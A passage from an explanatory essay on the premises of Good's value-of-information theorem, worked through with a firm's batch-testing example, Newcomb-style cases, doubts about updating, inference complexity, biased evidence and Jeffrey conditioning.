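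| The payoffs stay the same | Line 3 uses the same utilities as line 1 | A tested batch sells for the same price |
| Looking neither changes the state nor is evidence about it | Lines 2 and 4 use the same probabilities | The test doesn't damage the goods, and the decision to test is not a sign of a fault |
| Act-state independence | In lines 1 and 3, the probabilities are the same for every act | Deciding to ship neither causes a fault nor indicates one |
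| The possible results form a partition, and the agent learns the true one | Lines 2 and 3 | The test ends in a pass or a fail, and the firm doesn't mistake one for the other |
| The agent conditionalizes | The conditional probabilities in line 3 | After a fail, the firm gives a fault probability 0.69 |
| The agent picks the best act after each result | The maximum in line 3 | After a fail, the firm really does hold the batch back |
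| The agent is now certain that it will do both | Line 3, as a forecast of its own choices | The manager who orders the test trusts whoever will read it |
| The agent maximizes expected utility, with one definite probability for each state | Lines 1 and 3 | The firm gives the loss of 200 no weight beyond its probability |

A 90% accurate test sometimes gives the wrong result for a batch, but it can still satisfy the premise about partitions as long as the firm is not mistaken about what the result was.

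Good's restriction to finitely many acts and results guarantees that there is a best act to pick. It matters less than the premises in the table, since Skyrms reports that the argument extends to infinite cases under suitable mathematical conditions. Applying the theorem endlessly is a more serious problem. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can always put off its decision a little longer. The theorem seems to justify each extra look, but an agent that accepts every one never acts. Its overall policy violates the premises, because line 3 assumes that the agent makes a choice after looking.

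## Checking that looking is free and does not change the outcome

The first five premises in the table concern the circumstances of the choice, and the rest concern the agent's reasoning. Someone applying the theorem could easily check only the first premise, by asking whether the test has a price. Ahmed and Salow point out that looking is free only if it takes neither money nor time, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone should have every accountant check their tax return, or read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it.

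The firm's 90% test is worth 28 when it is free. Any one of these changes would make it worth less than nothing:

| What changes | Case | Value of deciding with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The free test | 68 | 28 |
| Price | The laboratory charges 30 | 38 | −2 |
| Delay | There is an even chance that the buyer goes elsewhere while the firm waits | 34 | −6 |
| Options | Testing breaks a seal, and then only the discount dealer will take the batch, for 25 | 25 | −15 |
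| Payoffs | A sound batch with a broken seal brings 50 instead of 100 | 32 | −8 |
| State | The test ruins one in four of the sound batches that pass | 14 | −26 |

The fee is the only one of these that the firm can subtract at the end. The other four change the acts, payoffs or probabilities in the calculation, so the firm has to start again from step 1. Delay is especially easy to miss when an agent makes many small observations, because each one may seem free even though the delays add up.

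### Tests that use up what they test

Skyrms illustrates the problem with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Abbott repeatedly asks whether it is dry, and Costello says yes. When the time comes to light it, Abbott asks again whether he is sure. Costello says he is because he lit it a little while ago to check, so his test has already used up the match.

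Costello's test was perfectly accurate and cost no money, but it used up the match. A firm that has to break some of its goods to test them has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the 90% test uses up a fraction *f* of the batch, and that gains and losses from shipping the rest shrink in proportion. Testing before deciding is then worth 68(1 − *f*), compared with 40 for shipping the whole batch untested, so the test is worthwhile only if it uses up less than about 41% of the batch. Even a perfect test must leave more than half of the batch, since 80(1 − *f*) has to exceed 40. A test that uses up the whole batch has a value of −40, however accurate it is.

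Skyrms also gives two formal conditions under which the theorem holds in *causal decision theory*. This theory values an act by what it would bring about, and it takes the states to be facts that the agent's act can't influence. If *c* is a consequence of the act, the expected utility of an act *d* is

U(d) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | d, s) u(c, d, s)

This version allows for chance, since the same act in the same state may have several possible consequences. The theorem carries over if, for every consequence, act, state and result *r*:

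- (I) u(c, d, s, r) = u(c, d, s)
- (II) P(c | d, s, r) = P(c | d, s)

Under condition (I), the result of the observation does not change how much the agent values a consequence. One of Schwarz's examples violates this condition. Someone would rather read a crime novel than a biography because of the suspense, but can first read a plot summary that names the villain. After reading the summary, they would prefer the biography. If the novel is worth 10 unspoiled and 3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6, looking first lowers the value of the choice from 10 to 6.

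Schwarz points out that this example also challenges the premise about partitions. Suppose the butler did it. *Knowing* this spoils the novel, but the fact alone doesn't, because a reader who didn't know it would enjoy the novel just as much. An accurate list of what the person might learn would therefore have to include the person's knowledge of who did it in every entry. The entries would then not cover all the possibilities, because they would leave out the one in which the person stays ignorant.

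Condition (II) means that once the agent knows the state, the result gives no further information about what an act will lead to. The match violates this condition because striking a dry match will almost certainly produce a flame, but striking one that has already lit will not. We could try to satisfy the condition by including "already burnt" among the states, but then lighting the match changes the state, which the proof also rules out.

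Both conditions are about the *result* of an observation. Neither mentions what might follow from the fact that the agent has looked at all.

### When someone else knows that the agent has looked

Looking might change how other people behave. Suppose a trader offers the firm a fixed price of 90 for the batch. The trader can get 120 from a sound batch and nothing from a faulty one, and can't tell them apart before buying. The firm can still ship to its usual customer on the same terms.

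If the firm hasn't tested, it prefers the trader's 90 to the 40 it expects from shipping. The trader is willing to buy because an untested batch is worth 0.8 × 120 = 96 to them on average.

Now suppose the firm makes a free and perfect test, and the trader knows this but not the result. The firm would ship a sound batch to its customer, since 100 is more than 90, so it would offer the trader only a faulty one. The trader works this out and refuses to buy. The firm gets 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 80. It loses 10 because the trader knows it tested, and it would pay up to that much for proof that it had not.

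If the firm could test in secret, it would ship sound batches for 100 and sell faulty ones to the unsuspecting trader for 90. The average would be 98, so the same test would be worth 8. The test would also do no harm if the firm could commit to offering the batch whatever the result, because the trader would then buy and the firm would get 90 as before.

Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, reports the general result for Bayesian games, in which players assign probabilities to what they don't know about the situation or each other. Players in such games may give free information a negative value. Relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can restore the usual result. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

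None of this refutes the theorem, because the test changes the trader's answer, which is one of the facts that determine what the firm's acts will pay. But a checker has to ask who will find out about the look, even when it is free and physically disturbs nothing.

### Newcomb's problem with a look inside

Looking can also be *evidence* about the state without changing it. The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

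Decision theorists disagree about what to do. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each state conditional on the act, P(s | d), so it values an act partly by what it indicates about the world. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that its followers take one box because doing so is strong evidence that they will get the million. They value one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and both at (0.1 × $1,000,000) + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theorists use the unconditional P(s) because the choice can't affect what is already in the box. If the probability that it is full is *p*, one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and both are worth $1,000 more, so they take both.

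In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. In Skyrms's description, the experimenter warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who are offered a look. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calls this case "Viewcomb" and adds a fee for choosing *without* looking.

An evidential decision theorist who looks will take both boxes, because that brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. But taking both is evidence that the box is empty, so before looking, the agent expects to get only $101,000 if it looks. If it doesn't look, it will take one box and expects $900,000. It therefore refuses to look and, as Wells calculates, would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

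Good's proof goes wrong here at line 3, which weights each result by its present probability, whether or not the agent looks. Schwarz makes this objection by imagining an agent who is convinced that they will take one box without looking. With a 90% accurate predictor, this agent thinks the box is full with probability 0.9. Line 3 then values the look at (0.9 × $1,001,000) + (0.1 × $1,000) = $901,000, which is $1,000 more than not looking. That figure is wrong for an evidential decision theorist, because the probability that the box is empty is 0.1 if the agent takes one box without looking and 0.9 if they look.

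Causal decision theorists have no reason to refuse a free look. They will take both boxes whatever they see, as they would have done without looking, so looking and not looking are both worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. The look is therefore worth zero, and they may accept or decline it when it is free, but they will look if choosing blind costs even a small fee.

Is it a mistake to pay to stay ignorant? In Viewcomb the people who pay end up richer on average than the causal decision theorists who look. Wells replies that this proves nothing, because the predictor gives most of the people who take one box a chance at a million and gives most of the others no such chance. He therefore constructs a case where everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000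 for it. A predictor then sets a light:

| | Predicted to take it for free | Predicted to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by a coin toss | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the agent believes the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that the agent is in the top right cell, where the check is certain, so paying is worth $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. Evidential decision theorists who look will therefore pay for the box either way and lose $2,000 on average. They do better if they pay the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then take the box for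 free, which loses $1,000 on average. Causal decision theorists look at the light, take the box for free, and gain $1,000 on average.

A reply, *Equal opportunities in newcomb's problem and elsewhere*, defends evidential decision theory. It argues that Wells's story can be turned into four different decision problems, and that the theory's followers do at least as well as their rivals in each. We can predict whether an agent will look without settling this argument, but we do have to know which theory the agent follows.

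### Correlated cases that trouble causal decision theory

Some correlations can still lead causal decision theory to advise against a free observation. This can happen when looking is "symptomatic", meaning that it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause (Maher 1990, *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*).

An example from Schwarz shows how this can happen. There is a black box and a white box, and the agent may take one. Before choosing, the agent may look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it predicted that the agent would look, or $2 in the white box if it predicted that the agent wouldn't. The other box is empty. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

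If the agent doesn't look out of the window, they take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If they do look, the act of looking will make them confident, whatever the weather, that the predictor foresaw it, and so they will take the black box. By their present probabilities, that box is worth only 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so they would rather not look.

According to Maher, these problems depend on the agent expecting to use causal decision theory for the later choice too. If agents can control their future choices, making a free observation is never the worse option under that theory. An agent who could ensure that it would take the white box would expect $1 whether or not it checked the weather.

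In another of Schwarz's cases, the money's location is correlated with the choice the agent would make without looking. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if nothing favored either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this hands the agent a note naming the box with the money, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is right. An agent who doesn't read the note can expect $1. One who reads it will take the box it names, which is worth $0.90. Reading the note and then ignoring it doesn't help, because agents who knew which box they would otherwise have taken would already know where the money was.

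Predictors like these are rare, but a firm can face a mild version of the problem. A manager may order tests mostly when something on the production line has seemed wrong, so the order itself is a sign of a fault. The manager can correct for this by treating the worry as evidence and raising the probability of a fault before deciding whether to test. Ordering the test may then give no further evidence of a fault.

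### Does every counterexample hide a cost?

A defender of the theorem could reply that looking isn't free in any of these cases. Savage observed that a person can ignore what they have seen, so we can test this reply by asking whether an agent who looked, and then did what they would have done anyway, would be worse off.

Costello, the reader and the trader each lost something by looking. Costello now has a burnt match to strike, the reader has a spoiled novel to read, and the firm offers the trader a batch that the trader won't buy. So the defender is right about these three cases.

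Looking does not itself change the outcome in Newcomb's problem or in Schwarz's two examples with boxes. Wells considers someone who looks into the opaque box and takes only that box whatever it contains. He calls this behavior insane, but such people do better on average than those who pay not to look, because they get the million just as often and save the fee. Someone who checks the weather and still takes the white box expects the same $1 as without checking. In these cases, the loss comes from what the agent will choose after looking.

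We could call that a cost too, but then the theorem would mean little more than that people should look unless they expect looking to leave them worse off. It seems better to admit that the theorem needs a premise about correlation as well as one about cost.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow recommend replacing the advice to look before you leap with a more general principle they call *Conditionality*. Under this principle, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can freely do so.

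This means choosing from a list of plans like Savage's, each of which specifies an act for every possible answer. Nobody has to learn the answer. The firm could install a machine that scans each batch and sends it to the truck or the storeroom without reporting the result. If the machine is as accurate as the 90% test, its best setting is worth 68, the same as testing and then choosing.

Savage's argument about plans is enough to prove Conditionality. It requires only that the agent rank the options in a consistent order, not that it maximize expected utility.

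Ahmed and Salow then show that getting from Conditionality to Good's theorem requires two further assumptions. The first is that any observation completely answers some question the agent could have specified in advance. Blurry observations, such as a glance at a clock face without marks, may not do this, and they raise problems about updating that need separate treatment. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same outcome as choosing the best plan beforehand.

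Their counterexample to the second assumption uses a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and a person faces two separate choices, first between A and B and then between C and D. The prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. An expected-utility maximizer cannot have both preferences, because A differs from B exactly as C differs from D. The last column is the same within each pair, and by the *independence axiom*, a prize that two options share should not affect which one a person prefers.

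Suppose the person can find out, before each choice, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, A and C both offer a 10/11 chance of 5 million, while B and D both give 1 million for certain. The person now has no reason to treat the two choices differently. If they choose the chance of 5 million, they will take C, even though they preferred D before looking. If they choose the certain million, they will take B, even though they preferred A before looking. So in at least one of the choices, they have a reason not to look.

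Conditionality still holds in this case. In the first choice, a plan can specify A or B for low numbers and A or B for high ones. Since both pay nothing for high numbers, the four plans amount to A and B, and the person can pick A as before. The loss arises only if a later self with different preferences makes the choice. Ahmed and Salow take no position on whether rationality requires the independence axiom. They say only that this isn't obvious, and so the theorem isn't obvious either.

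They present Conditionality as a platitude, and it is too weak to imply that anyone should look. It is still useful to a checker, who can ask whether looking will lead the agent to carry out the plan it now considers best, instead of asking whether information is good to have.

### Questions to ask about a look

1. If the agent looked and then did what it would have done anyway, would it lose anything?
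2. How much money, time and material will the look use up, including any waiting?
3. Will every option still be available afterwards, with the same payoffs?
4. Could the look alter the thing the agent is looking at?
5. Who will know that the agent has looked, and what will they do differently?
6. Is the decision to look a sign of anything that matters to the choice? Is the choice that would follow?
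7. If so, does the agent care about what its acts indicate, or only about what they cause?
8. Can the agent commit itself now to the plan it thinks best, or will it choose afresh after looking?

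## Checking that the agent will update by conditionalization

Good's proof assumes that the agent will conditionalize and then pick the best act, and that the agent is certain, before it looks, that it will do both. Skyrms gives an example of each kind of failure.

In the first case, you are a prisoner of Khan, the *Star Trek* villain, and you firmly believe that he is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you conditionalize on the opposite of whatever result you see. In the second case, a compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. Because the firm has only two acts to choose from, it would behave the same way in either case, holding back a batch that passes and shipping one that fails. With the 90% test, that plan is worth −28, compared with 40 for shipping untested, so a free test would be worth −68.

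Whether Khan really has a worm doesn't affect the prisoner's calculation. A prisoner who wrongly expects the worm will still refuse to look, and one who doesn't expect a real worm will accept. So to predict whether an agent will look, we need to know how it expects to update, but whether it gains by looking depends on how it actually updates.

### Doubting one's own updating

Sven Neth (2023) argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent's mild doubt about whether it will conditionalize is enough to make it refuse free information, and that we should all have such a doubt. Neth calls an agent *immodest* if it is certain that it will conditionalize, and *modest* if it gives positive probability to failing to do so.

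The case for modesty starts from the fact that an agent may fail to conditionalize, for example after a stroke. Psychologists have documented systematic departures from conditionalizing, such as the gambler's fallacy of thinking that heads makes tails more likely on the next flip of a fair coin. An immodest agent that does conditionalize can never come to doubt that it will, because conditionalizing keeps a probability of zero at zero. It would remain certain even if it learned that it had just taken a drug that causes the gambler's fallacy. Arguments that agents *should* conditionalize don't remove the doubt, since someone can plan to run a 10K race and still think they may not finish.

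Neth's main example is Ann, who knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Either bet is worth (0.5 × $1) − (0.5 × $2) = −$0.50, so she would decline if she chose now. She can look at the first flip before choosing. If she conditionalizes, she will still decline, because the flips are independent. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 0.9 confident that the second flip will differ from the first. She would then take a bet that she now values at −$0.50. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, which is negative for any ε above zero.

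The later Ann would value her bet at $0.70, but the present Ann doesn't defer to that opinion. She therefore violates the reflection principle, which requires that an agent's present probabilities, conditional on her having certain future probabilities, equal those future probabilities. Neth therefore measures the value of information by what the agent *now* expects from the act it will choose later.

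In that example the first flip is useless even to a perfect reasoner. Neth's second example gives Ann something to learn. The coin has an unknown bias, and after one head she should think another has probability 2/3. She can now make a small bet, which wins or loses $1, or a large one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes, she will make the small bet on the side that came up, which is worth $1/3. If she overreacts to the first flip, she will make the large bet, which by her present lights is worth −$2. Looking is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse if ε is above 1/7. (Neth describes overreaction as becoming 0.9 confident. At exactly 0.9 the small and large bets tie, so the example needs a figure slightly higher.)

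Someone could object that an agent who might commit the gambler's fallacy isn't fully rational, so Ann's case doesn't show anything about rational agents. Neth replies that Ann may never commit it. If she has seen all her friends commit it and has good reason to think she is like them, it would be a mistake for her to be certain of her own reliability. That seems right, and it means that maximizing expected utility doesn't by itself require anyone to accept free information, although Good's proof is still valid.

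Neth thinks modesty also explains some ordinary habits. Teachers grade papers without names because they might give too much weight to a student's previous grade, and investors avoid checking their portfolios daily because they might react to noise. Neth concedes other explanations, such as a dislike of bad news.

### A firm that may misread its test

Suppose the firm thinks that, with probability *e*, it will treat a pass as a fail and a fail as a pass. With the 90% test, it gets 68 if it reads the result properly and −28 if it reverses it. The average is 68(1 − *e*) − 28*e* = 68 − 96*e*. Subtracting the 40 from shipping untested leaves 28 − 96*e*, so the test is worth taking only if *e* is below about 0.29. The same calculation for other tests gives:

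| Accuracy of test | Value of test | Worth taking if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 − 120*e* | 0.33 |
| 90% | 28 − 96*e* | 0.29 |
| 80% | 16 − 72*e* | 0.22 |
| 70% | 4 − 48*e* | 0.08 |
| 67% | 0.4 − 40.8*e* | 0.01 |

The 67% test has almost no value even to an agent that always reads the result correctly, so a 1% chance of reversing the result is enough to eliminate that value.

The chance of misreading would do less harm if the firm allowed for it when choosing. It would then in effect have a less accurate test. With *e* at 0.4, the 90% test would be right only 58% of the time, so the firm would ignore the result and ship, and the test would be worth 0. The same test is worth −10.4 to a firm that takes its reading at face value. The theorem fails only for this second firm, because it now doubts a reading that it will trust when it chooses.

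The manager who orders a test may also not be the person who acts on the result. As Neth notes, Good pointed out in 1974 that the theorem doesn't apply to deciding whether *someone else* should learn more before choosing.

### Why any doubt is enough for some decision

Neth proves that for every modest agent, there is some decision in which free information has negative value. Neth proves this by constructing a bet that only a mistaken updater would accept.

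After a fail on the 90% test, the firm should assign probability 0.31 to the batch being sound. Suppose it might mistakenly assign 0.40 instead, and that it is offered a side bet that pays 65 if the batch is sound, loses 35 if it is faulty, and is cancelled if the batch passes. The bet breaks even at a probability of 0.35, between the two figures. Without looking at the result, the firm values the bet at (0.08 × 65) − (0.18 × 35) = −1.1 and declines. If it looks, it still declines if it updates correctly, but accepts if it makes the mistake. Looking is therefore worth −1.1 times the probability of the mistake, with no gain to offset the loss. Such a bet exists for any gap between the right probability and the mistaken one, however small.

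The construction also suggests why the result need not matter much in practice. Its payoffs were chosen to fit the mistake, and the loss shrinks as the mistake becomes less likely. Choosing wrongly about the batch can cost the firm at most 200, so a 1% chance of error can't reduce the value of any test by more than 2. A loss of 2 is serious for the 67% test but trivial for the 90% test. A checker therefore has to compare the value the test would have for a perfect updater with the expected loss from a mistake, and can usually do so roughly.

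It is also worth checking Neth's assumption that, given the result, the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is really best. A clairvoyant who sees heads and somehow knows that tails will follow does better by departing from conditionalization. Similarly, an experienced inspector who overrides the figures on a hunch may be right more often than one who follows them. Neth proves that if the assumption holds, doubts about updating can never make information *more* valuable.

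### When updating is too hard to compute

Neth remarks that AI agents can malfunction too, and has since applied the argument to AI systems that are meant to defer to people. Even a machine that works perfectly may fail to conditionalize, because doing so can take too much computation.

A *Bayesian network* is a common way to store probabilities about many variables. It records which variables directly depend on which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. To conditionalize using such a network, an agent must compute the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast"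 here if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems.

Finding a probability in a Bayesian network can be hard because the network can encode logical puzzles, as *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins 2013) explains. One such puzzle is to determine whether a formula built from true-or-false statements is true under any combination of their truth values. A network can represent each statement by a fair coin flip, with further variables that compute step by step whether the formula is true. The last variable then has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some combination works. An agent that could always find this probability quickly could solve any such puzzle quickly, even though 40 statements already have about a trillion combinations.

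Approximating the answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Huggins reports that Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the true probability, or within a fixed ratio of it. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes that this holds for any permitted error below 0.5. An agent that always answered "one half" would never be off by more than 0.5, so in the worst case a fast method can't guarantee greater accuracy than that.

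These results rule out a fast, general-purpose method that is guaranteed to update correctly, or nearly so, on every network, so a designer who claims to have one should be doubted. But they don't show that any particular network is hard to update, or that hard networks are common. The firm's network has two variables, the state of the batch and the test result, and updating it takes one division. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that their hardness result concerns networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also found a fast randomized method for networks without such extremes. Roughly, the method requires that the probability of each value of a variable not vary too much with the variables it depends on. The puzzle-solving network doesn't meet this condition, because its earlier variables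 determine the later ones.

The hardness results also don't give an agent a reason to avoid looking. Calculating probabilities *before* any observation can be just as hard, so an agent that can't work out what to do after a look may not know what to do without one. And a system needs only enough accuracy to pick the right act. After the 90% test, the probability of a fault should be 0.03 or 0.69, and the firm ships if it is below 1/3, so an estimate that is off by 0.3 either way would still lead to the right choice. If the system instead takes a week to compute an exact answer, the look is no longer free, because the firm has to account for the delay.

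### Evidence that overlaps

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can go wrong if it conditionalizes on the wrong thing. The proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, as a pass and a fail do, but many true things that someone might tell the firm don't form one.

Suppose any fault is in either the wiring or the casing, each with probability 0.1, and never in both. A buyer offers a fixed 50 for the batch. Shipping is worth 40, so the firm would sell. Before the firm sells, a laboratory offers to name one sound part for free. If one part is faulty, the laboratory will name the other. If both are sound, it will toss a coin to decide which to name.

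The laboratory names the wiring, which rules out a wiring fault. The firm conditionalizes on "the wiring is sound" and lowers the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Shipping now seems to be worth 66.7, so the firm turns down the 50 and ships. It would have done the same had the laboratory named the casing. By the firm's original probabilities, shipping in either case is worth 40, so the report, though free and truthful, leaves the firm 10 worse off than if it had taken the 50.

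This is a version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows doesn't hide the prize. *Updating Probabilities* (2014), a paper on such puzzles, distinguishes a "naive" set of possibilities, which covers only the state of the world, from a "sophisticated" one, which also covers what the source would have said in each state. In the sophisticated set, the laboratory names the wiring with probability 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the probability that it names the wiring and the batch is faulty is 0.1. The probability of a fault given *that the laboratory named the wiring* is therefore 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the same as before. The firm sells for 50, and the report is worth zero, as it should be. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also attributes the error to the choice of possibilities, not to conditioning itself.

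The naive method is safe if a source is equally likely to make a given statement in every state where the statement is true. Here the laboratory always names the wiring if the casing is faulty, but does so only half the time if the batch is sound. No other rule for sound batches would fix this, because the laboratory would have to name both parts every time. The sophisticated method always works in principle, but the firm must know the laboratory's rule. With a less predictable source, the firm may be unable to list everything the source might have said, and when.

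### Evidence the agent cannot identify

The firm could repair its mistake because it knew what the laboratory had said. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, describes a harder case. Someone is about to look at and smell a wall. The wall is almost certainly red sandalwood, but it may be white sandalwood under a red light, or ordinary red wood scented with sandalwood perfume. Das assumes that evidence can include facts about the outside world, such as that the wall is red, and not just how things seem. If the wall only *looks* red, the person gets no evidence about its color, but can't tell that this has happened.

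| Wall | Present probability | What the person learns | Later probability of red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | 0.99 | It is red and it is sandalwood | 1 |
| White sandalwood, red light | 0.005 | It is sandalwood | about 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood, perfume | 0.005 | It is red | about 0.995 |

Everything the person might learn is true, yet their probability of red sandalwood will rise whichever wall it is. That breaks the martingale property, because the later probabilities can't average to the present one if all of them are higher. Das proves that any inquiry biased in this way makes free information harmful in some decision. Suppose the person can choose between a gamble that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a guaranteed 0.9925. They now value the gamble at 0.99, so they prefer the guaranteed amount, but after looking they will always take the gamble.

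Ahmed and Salow give a more dramatic example of a blurry observation. A clock has a single hand and no marks, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can reliably place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so they now think an even number has probability 2/3. Wherever the hand points, the glance favors the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. Suppose two bets, one on odd and one on even, each cost 60 cents and pay $1. The person would buy neither before looking, but will always buy the losing one afterwards.

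If the person knew that their evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", they could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow deny that the person knows this, because no one could locate the hand that precisely from a glance. They admit that the example depends on how the person divides their confidence among the three positions. Someone who gave 0.8 to the middle one would buy the winning bet every time. No price for the bets makes the example work unless the two outer positions together get more than half the probability. Ahmed and Salow reply that people could divide their confidence this way, for instance if their guesses were right one time in three and never out by more than one position.

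Overlap of this kind doesn't always do harm. Das reports a result by the economist John Geanakoplos for agents whose evidence is always true and always includes the fact that they have that evidence. For these agents, the theorem still holds if any two possible pieces of evidence either have no possibilities in common or one leaves open every possibility that the other does. "It is red" and "it is sandalwood" fail this condition because they overlap, but each leaves open a wall that the other rules out.

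### Conditionalizing on having received the evidence

The repair to the laboratory's report suggests a general rule. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Miriam Schoenfield argues that an agent who learns P should conditionalize on the proposition that it *learned* P. The propositions "I learned exactly this" form a partition even if the things learned overlap, so Good's proof applies to an agent that is certain to follow the rule.

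For the clock, though, the person gets the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only if the hand is at 53, so under the rule they should become certain that it is at 53, which their eyesight doesn't allow. Das objects that, under the rule, someone who learns only that the wall is sandalwood should become certain that it is white, although their evidence seems to support its being red sandalwood. In a simpler case, Das supposes that a wall will look red whatever its color and that the person will count "it is red" as evidence even if it is false. The rule then leaves their probability that the wall is red at 0.99, which Das considers a failure to respond to evidence that settles the matter.

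Das's last complaint is the least persuasive for anyone with a decision to make. If the wall would look red whatever its color, its looking red is no reason to become more confident, and the person who stays at 0.99 avoids the bad bet. Das fears that such caution would leave us unable to justify any belief about the outside world, but a bettor can manage without certainty. The clock example is a more serious problem, because the person can't follow a rule that depends on knowing exactly what they have learned. If they try to follow it and may fail, they are in Ann's position and have to weigh the chance of a mistake against what they could gain from the glance.

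Written results mostly avoid this difficulty. A firm that reads "pass" on a laboratory's report can conditionalize on having received that result, provided the firm also considers which results the laboratory would have sent and which it would have withheld.

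## Applying the theorem when the evidence is uncertain

A firm that reads "pass" on a laboratory's report has a definite result to conditionalize on, but someone who looks at an object in poor light may not. In *Superconditioning* (2024), the philosopher Simon Huttegger gives the example of a piece of furniture in a room too dim for anyone to be sure of its color. Looking at it makes some colors more probable and others less probable, but none certain.

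Suppose the firm's goods sometimes have discolored casings, and the firm assigns probability 0.3 to this batch having them. A batch with discolored casings is faulty with probability 0.55, and a batch with clean ones is faulty with probability 0.05, so the overall probability of a fault is still 0.2. In daylight an inspector could see whether the casings were discolored. But the warehouse is dim, and after looking she will be either 90% or 10% sure that they are.

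### Jeffrey conditioning

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. *Jeffrey conditioning* applies when experience changes the probabilities of a partition E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>, ... without making any member certain. The new probability of any proposition A is then

P<sub>new</sub>(A) = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(A | E<sub>i</sub>) P<sub>new</sub>(E<sub>i</sub>)

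If the inspector ends up 90% sure that the casings are discolored, her new probability of a fault is (0.55 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.5. If she ends up 10% sure, it is (0.55 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.9) = 0.1. In daylight, her probability that the casings are discolored would become either 1 or 0, and the rule would give the same answer as conditionalization.

The formula keeps the old conditional probabilities, 0.55 and 0.05. This is right only if the look changes her opinion about the fault solely by changing her opinion about the casings. If she also smells burning, 0.55 may be too low for a discolored batch, and she needs a finer partition that covers smells as well as colors.

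The rule also doesn't determine the 90%. The inspector's probability changes during the inspection, and neither she nor anyone else can say exactly how; only the arithmetic after that is visible. Huttegger uses Skyrms's term "black box" for the hidden part of the process.

### Treating the final belief as the result

Good's proof needs a list of possible results. The inspector can't list everything she might see in the gloom, but she can list the probabilities she might come out with. In 1989 Paul Graves used this idea to extend Good's theorem to Jeffrey conditioning. As Skyrms sketches it, the proof goes like this:

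1. The agent has present probabilities about its own final probabilities. The firm thinks the inspector will end up at 0.5 for a fault with probability 0.25, and at 0.1 with probability 0.75.
2. The agent trusts the process. Conditional on its ending up with certain final probabilities, its present probabilities equal those final ones.
3. The agent is sure that it will use Jeffrey conditioning on a known partition. The final probabilities of the partition's members therefore settle all its other final probabilities.
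4. So its present probabilities are just what they would be if the observation produced a statement of those final probabilities and the agent conditionalized on the statement.
5. The possible statements form a partition, and Good's argument applies to them.

For the firm, the probability that the batch is faulty *and* the inspector ends up at 0.5 is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Working out the other combinations in the same way gives the expected utility from each column:

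| | Ends at 0.5 | Ends at 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | −12.5 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
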